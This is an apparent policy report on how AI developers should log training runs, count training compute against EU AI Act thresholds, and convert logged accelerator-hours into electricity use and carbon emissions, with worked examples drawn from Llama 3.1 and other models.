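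The status of a failed run can also change. A developer might discard a version in March, then merge its parameters into a released model in June. The Commission would then count the computation used to produce the discarded version. The developer should add a dated correction to the "outcome" field and leave the original entry in place.

### Rules that are hard to game

The case for counting nearly everything is that developers will move work into any activity regulators exempt, as Casper and his co-authors argue in *Practical Principles*. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had improved it by distillation from R1, another of its models, but the $6 million did not include R1's training.

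Three of the seven principles proposed by Casper and his co-authors concern what to count, including the exemptions for open resources and for work that only reduces risks to society. Under their safeguard for the open-resources exemption, regulators could still count anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model or a dataset and then continue from it with the count reset to zero. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such safeguard, although a company would have to give its data to competitors to exploit the exemption.

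Erben and colleagues reject the exemption for safety work. They argue that safety training is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable, and that exemptions based on purpose weaken the whole measure. *Practical Principles* acknowledges the difficulty and would require an auditable justification for each exemption. An auditor could examine that justification, but would also have to judge the developer's motives, which is harder than checking its logged hours. For a threshold meant to track capability, Erben and colleagues' position is simpler to enforce.

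The next two principles let developers estimate what they cannot measure, such as the computation behind requests to another company's model, but require them to itemise the total and explain their estimates and exemptions. Itemising is the most useful of the proposals for a training log, because it lets a regulator recalculate the total under a different rule without going back to the developer.

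The last two principles are that lawmakers should set separate thresholds for cost and computation, and update them regularly. Separate thresholds would catch a developer that keeps its computation low by paying people to write training data, or its costs low by having a model generate it. Erben and colleagues doubt that cost is practical to measure, since nobody has settled whether to include salaries and experiments. For example, Thomson's final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, while the whole project, including staff and reusable research, cost about $40 million.

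### How much detail to keep, and for how long

On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. They conclude that submitting a log for each chip would be unwieldy and suggest that regulators accept the total running time, the average share of chips taking part and their average utilisation. They still want developers to keep detailed records in case a regulator asks for them.

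An auditor who sees only averages cannot tell very different events apart. In the example run, the chips were active for 90% of the allocated time. That average would result if the whole cluster stopped for half an hour every five hours, as in the sample entry, or if 9,000 chips worked on the declared model without a break while the other 1,000 trained something else. Over 60 days at 40% utilisation, those 1,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 20 times the amount at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

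If the log holds only averages, the auditor also has nothing to sample. With individual records, an auditor could pick 50 chips at random and compare their hours with invoices, repair tickets and serial numbers. An average can only be compared with another average, which the developer probably calculated from the same data.

The detailed data is small enough to keep. If every chip in the example run reported its power once a minute, the file would contain 864 million readings. At eight bytes each, that is about 7 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. The main difficulties are sending such files to regulators, protecting them and finding people to read them. A developer could instead submit entries like the one above, keep hourly totals for each server, and let an auditor inspect samples of the minute-by-minute readings at the developer's premises.

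Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the training compute, unless the authority asks for them. In the example run, 20% is 2.88 million allocated accelerator-hours, more than DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training. This exemption may be reasonable in a report to a regulator who only needs to know whether a model is far above a threshold, but in the log itself it would allow a developer to train a second large model without tracking it in detail.

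Developers should keep the log entries, invoices, meter readings and hourly totals at least until the Commission's time limits for fines have passed, which can take ten years or more. They could delete most of the minute-by-minute readings sooner, once an auditor has examined them and chosen a random sample to keep. If the developer chose the sample itself, it could keep the readings from the 9,000 chips that worked on the declared model and delete those from the other 1,000.

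## Turning logged hours into a count of operations

A log records hours, but the legal thresholds are in operations. A developer can convert hours into operations if it knows how fast its chips worked. It can also calculate the operations directly from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The European Commission accepts either method in its guidelines.

### Counting from the hardware

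The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of accelerators, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one accelerator in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. In the example run, 12.96 million active hours equal 4.67 × 10^10 accelerator-seconds. At peak speed, the accelerators would have performed 4.67 × 10^25 operations. They averaged 40% of peak speed, so the total is 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25.

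The utilisation has to match the hours. A developer that multiplied the 14.4 million allocated hours by 40% would report 11% too much.

The Commission's example is an image generator with a billion parameters, whose model card (a published fact sheet) lists 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. Assuming a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the Commission gets about 10^23 FLOP (1.08 × 10^23 before rounding), just above the level at which it normally treats a model as general-purpose. At 46% utilisation, the total would be just below that level.

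### Counting from the model

The architecture formula needs no hours at all:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model makes a prediction, the chips multiply each parameter by a value and add the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so the total is six. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations because chip makers do the same when they state peak speeds. A developer that counted the pair as one would halve its total.

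A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens would need 1.86 × 10^25 FLOP, so the example run could have produced a model of that size. D, the number of training tokens, includes repeats. One model in the Commission's annex was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset as D would make the total 164 times too small.

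The formula suits "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens, well below the EU's threshold. With all 400 billion parameters, the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25, about four times the threshold. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they offer the formula only for dense models.

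Long inputs cause a smaller error. The formula omits the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The guidelines allow the formula if the parameters greatly outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in the input. Every language model passes that test, since a twelfth of even a 131,072-token input is only about 11,000. The Commission probably meant the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the models that Meta released in July 2024, has a width of 16,384. That is far more than a twelfth of 8,192, the length in tokens of the texts used for most of its training, but only 1.5 times a twelfth of 131,072, the length of the longest ones.

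The multiplier of six is also wrong for some kinds of training. During reinforcement learning, generating an attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another six. If the model generates ten attempts of equal length and learns from one, the total is 26 operations per parameter for each token it learns from. Parameters that a developer freezes during fine-tuning need only four operations per token, according to Erben and colleagues. The log therefore has to record generated tokens separately from training tokens, and which parts of the model were frozen.

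### Both formulas on Llama 3.1

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to test both methods on it. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. From these, the architecture formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used. Utilisation was between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of training, and 41% on the full cluster of 16,384 chips with texts of ordinary length. At 41%, the hardware formula gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 19% more than the architecture formula.

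Part of the gap comes from the work on long inputs. Erben and colleagues' detailed count, which includes that work, is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. At 41% utilisation, this would take about 27.8 million hours, which leaves 3 million unexplained. They cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%, and they roughly estimate that training on example answers added another 1% of the pretraining total. The model card gives a single figure for hours, so nobody outside Meta can tell how the rest were used, though a log with dated entries would show this.

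The methods give results that differ much more for the two smaller models, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens each. Meta published no utilisation figures for them, so the table uses the largest model's 41% for all three.

| Model | H100 hours | FLOP from the hours | FLOP from parameters and tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 2.1 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.0 |
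| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 1.02 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The smaller models probably ran at lower utilisation, or their logged hours include other work. Either way, an official who used the 41% figure would conclude that the 70B model had exceeded the EU's threshold, whereas the architecture formula puts it 37% below.

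### Where the utilisation figure comes from

An outsider usually has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. A utilisation of 20–60% would put the total for the example run's active hours between 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer can do better, because its training software records how many tokens each chip processes per second. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) analyzes Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Each A100 processed about 380 tokens per second, which at six operations per parameter per token is 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about half the chip's peak.

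But this calculation uses the architecture formula. If the developer puts the result into the hardware formula, the hours and the peak speed cancel out, leaving operations per token multiplied by the number of tokens. The two methods will then agree even if the developer miscounts the parameters. In the example run's log, the 40% comes from the training software, so an auditor who wants an independent check needs a utilisation figure based on the chips' own activity readings.

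But those readings include work the Commission does not count. While a model makes its predictions, the chips produce intermediate results called activations, which they need again to adjust the parameters. Storing activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them a second time. Recomputing all of them raises the usual six operations per parameter to eight. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* quotes a formula for training time from the training software Megatron-LM that uses this multiplier of eight. The Commission tells developers to leave recomputation out, since it saves memory without improving the model. If a developer's chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations with full recomputation, only 9 × 10^24 would count, and the model would be below the threshold. Meta's engineers saved enough memory to train on 8,192-token texts without recomputing, so this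 problem does not affect most of Llama's training.

### Peak speeds, mixed hardware and shared chips

The H100's peak doubles to 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP per second in an 8-bit format. If an official used that figure for Llama 3.1 405B with the same 41% utilisation, the total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Some chips also have a higher peak for models with half their parameters set to zero in a regular pattern, and a developer should use that figure only if it trained the model this way.

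Although the number format affects a chip's peak speed, the Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues agree, because models trained with equal numbers of operations differ only marginally in ability. They are less consistent about BitNet, an experimental design that stores each parameter in a single bit, for which they suggest that the multiplier might fall from 6 to 0.16. They derive this figure from the energy each operation uses, but an operation that uses less energy is still one operation. By their own rule, a developer should therefore count the operations the chips actually perform.

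For a mixed cluster, the guidelines let developers average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This gives the correct total only when all the chips run for the same length of time. Suppose a developer trains for 60 days on 5,000 chips like those in the example run, and for the first 20 days adds 5,000 older chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the correct total is 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. Applying the average peak to all the chip-hours gives 9.0 × 10^24, which would wrongly put the model below the EU's threshold. Separate log entries for each period or type of chip would prevent this error.

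Shared chips, by contrast, raise the total. If a second program using 8-bit numbers shared 1,000 of the example run's 10,000 chips, Erben and colleagues' rule of assuming the smaller format would add 10% to the total.

### The 30% margin

Under the guidelines, an estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the provider's best judgement. Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, not the true one, a developer can report up to 43% too much but at most 23% too little. The table compares this margin with the errors that single mistakes would cause in the example run, whose correct total is 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP.

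| Mistake | Total reported (FLOP) | Error as a share of the reported total | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using allocated hours with 40% utilisation | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10% too high | Yes |
| Assuming 50% utilisation | 2.3 × 10^25 | 20% too high | Yes |
| Assuming 30% utilisation | 1.4 × 10^25 | 33% too low | No |
| Counting full recomputation | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% too high | Yes |
| Using the 8-bit peak for 16-bit training | 3.7 × 10^25 | 50% too high | No |
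| Counting a multiplication and addition as one | 9.3 × 10^24 | 100% too low | No |

Counting recomputation and using allocated hours are each permissible errors on their own, but together they would make the total 32.5% too high, which is not permissible. Epoch AI gives its best rating, "Confident", to estimates that it expects to be within a factor of three of the truth. The Commission is therefore asking for much more precision than outsiders usually achieve, though a developer with a good log should be able to provide it.

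The margin matters most for reported totals between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, where the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. In this range, an auditor has reason to ask for measured utilisation and a detailed count of operations.

### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods using 23 estimates from Epoch AI's data. On average the results differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and they were strongly correlated (an R² of 0.897). A strong correlation is easy to get when some models use thousands of times more computation than others, so the factor of 1.4 is more informative. The typical gap between two reasonable estimates of the same run is therefore larger than the Commission's margin. Erben and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when some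 of the inputs are guesses. The estimates for the smallest Llama model, which relied on a borrowed utilisation figure, differ by more than that.

They would have developers report both results and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the results differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is about 18% above the lower one. Averaging helps when the errors are random, but if one method is wrong for a known reason, such as counting recomputation, correcting it is better than carrying part of the error into the final figure.

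Epoch AI prefers the architecture formula when it has the data, because that formula doesn't require an assumption about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators, since it works for any training method and does not require developers to reveal a model's design or the size of its dataset. Epoch AI works from published papers, but a regulator can ask for the log and use measured utilisation, which largely removes the hardware formula's main weakness.

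### Whether the count still predicts ability

Even an exact count is useful to a regulator only if it indicates something about the model. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disputed that it does in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a passage quoted by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She expected fixed thresholds to fail, arguing that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that thresholds don't account for data quality or improvements in technique.

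The Llama models offer evidence for both sides. From smallest to largest, the three sizes scored 69.4, 83.6 and 87.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so more computation produced better results within one family. But the 70B model, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, came within two points of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Meta also used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones, whose computation totals don't include the larger model's training.

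Erben and colleagues accept much of Hooker's criticism. They write that training compute predicts how well a model guesses the next token and is weakly related to average scores across many tests, but is a poor guide to performance on any single task. This is a serious concession because regulators may worry about particular tasks, such as help with cyberattacks. They also describe how direct preference optimisation, a refinement stage, raised the average score of Tülu 405B, an open model, from 58.2 to 61.2. This stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total.

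They defend the threshold on the grounds that it only has to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. The Commission can designate a capable model that falls below it, and can move the threshold as methods change. They recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Heim and Koessler (2024) similarly present compute thresholds as one tool among many, to be used alongside tests of what models can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the size of a pretraining run as "sometimes a proxy for risk" and expect that treaties may later have to cover other stages of a model's life.

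Evidence from 2026 has strengthened Hooker's side. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April, lists three ways to make a model more capable with little or no addition to the official count: letting it do more work on each answer, distilling it from a stronger model, and fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining. The first adds nothing to the training total, even though a model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to reason through 100,000. Erben and colleagues consider such work outside the scope of a threshold for developers. They also concede that compute-based regulation would fail entirely if developers stopped scaling up pretraining and relied on improving existing models with little computation, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this.

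The threshold has also become a poor filter. Bertuzzi expected tens of models above 10^25 FLOP, far more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would shorten the list by excluding models such as Llama 3.1 405B and the example run. The higher threshold would not catch a small model distilled from one of the largest, so Erben and colleagues' defence of the threshold depends on the Commission actually using its power to designate models by ability.

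## Turning logged hours into electricity and emissions

A developer can also convert logged hours into electricity. The formula is:

E = A × P × PUE

E is the electricity in kilowatt-hours, and A is the number of accelerator-hours. P is the average power, in kilowatts, drawn by one accelerator and its share of the rest of the server, including ordinary processors, memory and fans. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and losses in power distribution.

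In the example run, the accelerators were active for 12.96 million hours. At 1.0 kilowatt (kW) each, they used 12.96 gigawatt-hours (GWh). They sat idle for another 1.44 million allocated hours, which adds 0.43 GWh at 0.3 kW each. Multiplying the total by a PUE of 1.2 gives 16.1 GWh, so the developer would enter about 16,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the energy box of the EU's form. The calculation has to cover all allocated hours because idle accelerators still use electricity, even though they add nothing to the count of operations.

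### Rated power and measured power

Developers rarely publish P, so many estimates use the chip's rated power, the maximum on the maker's data sheet (700 watts for Nvidia's H100). The table applies this shortcut to all 14.4 million hours of the example run, first with the chip's rated power and then with that of a server holding eight H100s (10.2 kW).

| Power per accelerator | PUE | Result | Difference from 16.1 GWh |
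|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's rating, 0.7 kW | Left out | 10.1 GWh | 37% too low |
| Chip's rating, 0.7 kW | 1.2 | 12.1 GWh | 25% too low |
| Server's rating, 1.275 kW | 1.2 | 22.0 GWh | 37% too high |

The example's 1.0 kW per accelerator is close to the highest average that Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found for servers of this type in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*. They combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from a cloud company, covering nine training jobs. The most demanding job averaged 7.79 kW per server (76% of the server's rating), or 0.97 kW per accelerator. An idle server drew 1.8 kW, or 0.23 kW per accelerator. Using 0.23 kW instead of the example's 0.3 kW for idle accelerators would lower its total by less than 1%.

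Across these jobs, estimates based on the chip's power rating differed from the measured energy by 27% on average, and those based on the server's power rating differed by 37%. Newkirk and colleagues' statistical model was off by 11%, and by 5% on four jobs they had not used to build it. But their largest job ran on 512 accelerators for less than an hour, so a two-month run on 10,000 could behave differently.

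*Position* describes an estimate based on the chip's rated power as an upper bound, because chips typically draw 60–80% of that rating. This holds for the chip alone, but the estimate is usually too low for the whole server, and Newkirk and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. A server can still draw less than the estimate, as when one training a small image classifier averaged only 0.58 kW per accelerator.

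Sometimes even the chip's power rating is unavailable. *Made in Hungary* describes a model that OTP trained on 96 SambaNova accelerators for four months, or roughly 280,000 accelerator-hours. OTP published no energy figure, and SambaNova does not appear to have disclosed the chip's power draw, so outsiders cannot convert those hours into electricity use.

A developer without power readings can estimate power from utilisation. Enskat and Wiesner (2026) tested this in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* with almost 3,000 short training runs, each on one chip, across six types of accelerator. Power rose roughly in a straight line with utilisation. A line fitted to each type of chip predicted its power with an average error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of examples a chip processes at once) cut the error to about 1%. Enskat and Wiesner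 did not test the H100, and they measured only the chips, so a developer would still have to add the power used by the rest of the server.

Their results also show that chips can draw substantial power even at low utilisation. When chips processed one example at a time, utilisation fell below 1.3%, but they still drew about 60% as much power as when they processed 128 at a time. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, use a formula that does not account for this. For models without published energy data, they divide the number of operations by the chip's speed to get the hours, then multiply by its power. They scale both speed and power by the same utilisation factor, so it cancels out. This assumes that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws 40% of its rated power. Before their allowance for restarts and debugging, this method would give 4.4 GWh for the example run,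 about a quarter of the correct figure.

### Choosing a PUE

*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) gives a worldwide average PUE of 1.58 for 2023, and *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) cites an industry survey that put it at about 1.56 in 2024. Some large operators have much lower PUEs, and Alphabet reported 1.1 for 2023. The example run would use 14.7 GWh at a PUE of 1.1 and 20.9 GWh at 1.56, so an industry average is a poor guide to any one run. A developer should use the PUE of its own building for the months of the run, since cooling takes more electricity in hot weather.

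PUE also depends on which equipment the operator counts as computing rather than cooling. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, but pumps and chillers outside it do not, so an operator that replaced the fans with liquid cooling could use less electricity in total and still report a higher PUE. It is also easy to count the same losses twice. In a worked example, Newkirk and colleagues use a PUE of 1.1 and add 10% for power conversion and switching, although their definition of PUE already covers power distribution.

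### Where to measure the power

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by metering the run. The table compares four places to do it.

| Place | What the reading includes | Main source of error | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sensor | One accelerator | About 5% either way, and gaps between samples | Whoever runs the server's software |
| Server | Processors, memory, fans and power-supply losses as well | Other jobs on the same server | Server's operator |
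| Rack | All the equipment on one power distribution unit | Equipment that does not belong to the run | Data-centre operator |
| Building | Cooling, lighting and other customers as well | Dividing the total among users | Data-centre operator; the electricity company, for its billing meter |

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the power sensors on more than 70 Nvidia chips and found an error of 5%, which is about 35 watts on an H100 at full power. Nvidia states that the sensors are accurate to within 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor also samples power for only a quarter of the running time. In one test, the same short program appeared to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts.

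The gaps should matter less over 60 days, because the sensor takes tens of millions of readings and the high and low ones mostly cancel out. They could still bias the total if their timing matched a repeating pattern in the training. Newkirk and colleagues saw one such pattern, in which the power of all the servers in a job dipped together as the chips waited for one another's results. A calibration error in the same direction on every chip would also bias the total.

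A server's own power reading covers more of the equipment than the chip sensor does, but it can include power unrelated to the run. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that on a server shared with other users, this reading was about 11 times the energy of the job. On another server, reserved for a single job, it was still 3.9 times the chip sensor's figure, mostly because seven other accelerators were drawing power while idle. Comparing the server's power before and during the job was more useful. The job raised it by 349 watts, of which the chip sensor registered 270. The job also caused the remaining increase of about 80 watts, which went to the rest of the server.

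Ebert, Alder and colleagues recommend metering every server used for a run and adding up the readings. Rack readings also work if the racks hold exactly the equipment the run used. In a 2023 industry survey they cite, 66% of data centres could track power at least by rack, but only about a third could track it for individual servers and match the readings to an inventory. They assume that the data centres used for the largest models can already do this, since electricity is a major cost.

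If several jobs share a rack, someone has to divide the rack's power reading among them. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) describes a research cluster that recorded each machine's activity every minute for seven weeks and matched it with readings from the rack's power unit. The researchers then trained a small neural network to estimate power from activity. The example run doesn't need such a model because it has 1,250 servers to itself. Its rack meters would directly measure the 13.4 GWh used for computing, and only the PUE would need to be estimated.

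When a developer rents accelerators, the electricity figure is harder to obtain but more credible, because the data-centre operator has the meters and the developer cannot alter them. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act requires operators to tell customers each year how much electricity is attributable to them. Ebert, Alder and colleagues suggest this requirement as a model for cloud companies elsewhere. Under such a rule, fewer developers could enter "N/A" on the EU's form. If the developer owns the data centre, the electricity company's meter may be the only one outside its control, so an auditor would want to compare the log with reports for the whole building.

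### Software estimators tested against meters

Researchers often use CodeCarbon, a free program that reads the sensors in a computer's chips, estimates the rest and converts the result into emissions. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked it against a cheap plug-in energy meter while running 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation. CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20–30% too low because it cannot detect what the power supply and other parts use. Estimates that assumed a constant 300 watts were off by up to 40%, too high for small models and too low for large ones.

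Fischer tested finished models, while Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) tested training. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, they trained image classifiers on a server with four H100s and connected a calibrated laboratory meter to its power supplies. CodeCarbon's estimates were at most 10.3% too low, but the error was this small only because two larger errors partly cancelled out. CodeCarbon assumes 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, which came to 750 watts on this server, but the memory drew only 12. This overestimate offset most of the roughly 780 to 940 watts used by parts that no sensor covered. CodeCarbon could be much further off on a server with less memory.

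Kocher and colleagues also found a fault in nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool for reading the chip's sensor. They set it to take ten readings a second, but in 39% of the passes through the training data it took ten or fewer in about 12 seconds, and it underreported the power draw. Reading the sensor through Nvidia's underlying software library solved the problem. This is a good reason for a log to name the program that took each reading as well as the sensor.

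A high correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, as with the two ways of counting operations. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a 99% correlation between the power sensors in Intel processors and measurements of the electricity supply, but a sensor that always read half the true value would have a perfect correlation. In Kocher and colleagues' tests, CodeCarbon had a correlation of 0.99 with the laboratory meter, but its totals were too low.

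When CodeCarbon cannot read a sensor, it assumes 50% of the chip's rated power, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026). For the example run, that assumption would give 5 GWh for the accelerators, while the whole system used 13.4 GWh before cooling. CodeCarbon is useful for dividing electricity among jobs, but the total should come from a meter. If that isn't possible, a developer could meter one server of each type and use the result to correct the estimates for the others. A similar correction reduced Kocher and colleagues' largest error to 6.6%.

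### From electricity to emissions

Emissions are the electricity multiplied by an emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide equivalent released for each kilowatt-hour. The factor varies widely, even within Europe. Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives about 20 grams for Sweden, 350 for Germany and 700 for Poland. The example run would emit about 320 tonnes in Sweden, 5,600 in Germany and 11,200 in Poland.

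These are location-based factors, which describe the grid where the computers are. A market-based factor describes the electricity that the company has contracted to buy. If the developer trained in Poland and bought green-electricity certificates for all 16.1 GWh, it could report 11,200 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 11,390 tonnes location-based and zero market-based for its three models. The location-based figure is more useful for auditing training because it follows from the logged electricity and the site, while the market-based figure also depends on contracts outside the log.

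Location-based factors also depend on the method used to calculate them. An average factor covers every power station on the grid, while a marginal factor covers only those that would produce more to meet extra demand. Newkirk and colleagues give an average of 428 grams per kilowatt-hour for Iowa's grid, but 806 grams using the US Environmental Protection Agency's "non-baseload" factor, which leaves out plants that run constantly. The example run's emissions would be 6,900 tonnes using the average and 13,000 tonnes using the non-baseload factor. The average is suited to calculating a company's share of existing emissions, and the marginal factor to estimating how much the run increased the grid's emissions.

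Estimation tools may apply a built-in emission factor without the user noticing. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) lists built-in factors from 301 to 475 grams per kilowatt-hour, some of them averages for 2018 or 2019. Depending on the factor used, the estimate for the example run ranges from 4,800 to 7,600 tonnes, and none of these estimates accounts for where the run took place.

A developer therefore has to log where and when each hour of computing took place. If it moved the example run from Poland to Sweden halfway through, the emissions would be about 5,800 tonnes, but an auditor would calculate 11,200 from a log that named only Poland and 320 from one that named only Sweden. The time matters because the mix of power stations changes with the weather, the season and the time of day. For a run that draws steady power, the differences between day and night largely average out,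 and a single emissions factor for those two months would be adequate. A developer that paused training whenever the grid was short of clean power would need hourly records to prove that this reduced emissions. The log should keep the kilowatt-hours themselves, so that an auditor can apply a different factor later.

### Software Carbon Intensity for AI

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, has a method for turning these figures into a score. Software Carbon Intensity for AI extends an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, and uses this formula:

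SCI = (E × I + M) / R

E is the electricity used, including by hardware that is reserved but idle, and I is the emission factor of the local grid. M is a share of the emissions from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. R is a unit of work. Developers can choose a FLOP, a training token or a parameter, while companies that use finished models have other units, such as a generated image. The method excludes carbon offsets, so buying them does not improve a developer's score.

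To find M, the developer multiplies the hardware's lifetime emissions from manufacture and disposal by the share of its life spent on the run and by the share of the equipment reserved. If these emissions are 500 kilograms per accelerator, including its part of the server, and the hardware lasts four years, M is about 205 tonnes for 10,000 accelerators over 60 days. In Germany, the total would be about 5,830 tonnes, or about 312 grams per 10^18 operations for a run of 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP.

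Each choice of R rewards something different. If the developer had trained twice as long on the same chips for no benefit, emissions and operations would both double, so the score per FLOP would stay the same. The score per parameter improves if the developer makes the model larger and trains it on less data. Regulators would need the total emissions as well as the score, and the total is easier to compare with a log.

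The Green Software Foundation promotes the method as a way to fill gaps in the AI Act, but it concedes that developers report their own scores and no independent body has to verify them. It also acknowledges that manufacturers rarely publish the data needed for M, and that using average rather than marginal factors can change the result considerably.

### What accelerator-hours leave out

Measurements on a single server miss the electricity used by the switches and cables that connect thousands of accelerators, and by the storage for training data and saved versions of the model. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) starts with 0.6 kW per H100, adds 30% for processors, memory and networking, and applies a PUE of 1.08, which converts 2,020 H100-hours into 1.7 MWh. It lists every assumption so that readers can substitute their own. A large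 developer could meter its network and storage and divide the total among runs in proportion to their accelerator-hours.

Manufacturing the hardware accounts for a larger share of a run's emissions when the grid is cleaner. If making each accelerator emitted 500 kilograms, an invented figure, manufacturing would account for about 2% of the example run's emissions in Poland and 39% in Sweden. Published estimates vary almost as much, with the Green Software Foundation citing figures from around 10% to over 60% of a data centre's lifetime emissions.

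Experiments can use far more electricity than the final run. The most detailed evidence comes from Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters made by the French laboratory Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the laboratory's logs for 3,534 training runs. Training the final versions took less than 4% of the computing time. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and tests of safety and of individual design choices 11%. The ratio of total computing to final training depends heavily on how new the design is. It was about 40 for Moshi's main model, but only 6.5 for the more conventional language model it was built on.

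Within weeks, a finished model can use more electricity answering requests than it used in training. Ebert and colleagues' survey of environmental rules cites Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text request to Gemini and an estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion requests a day. At those rates, a model would use 16.1 GWh, the same as in training, in about 27 days. At 18 watt-hours, an outside estimate the survey cites for a medium-length request to GPT-5, it would use that much in less than nine hours. A training log doesn't record the number of requests or the energy each one uses.

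### Published figures for training runs

Early disclosures reported much less electricity than in the example run. BLOOM, from 2022, was among the first large models to have its footprint studied in detail. Ebert, Alder and colleagues cite 51.7 MWh for training the 7-billion-parameter version and another 7.6 MWh for fine-tuning. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) lists 324 MWh for OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2022.

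Readers can check part of the energy estimate for Noor, a family of Arabic language models also from 2022, only because its developers published the hours, the hardware and the PUE. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026), training the four models took 41.6 MWh, and earlier research took 16,800 hours on A100 chips, or 10.7 MWh. Each server used for that research had four A100s rated at 400 watts each and two processors rated at 280 watts each. With the stated PUE of 1.35, those ratings give 12.2 MWh. Counting only one of the two processors gives 10.7 MWh, so the published figure may contain a small error.

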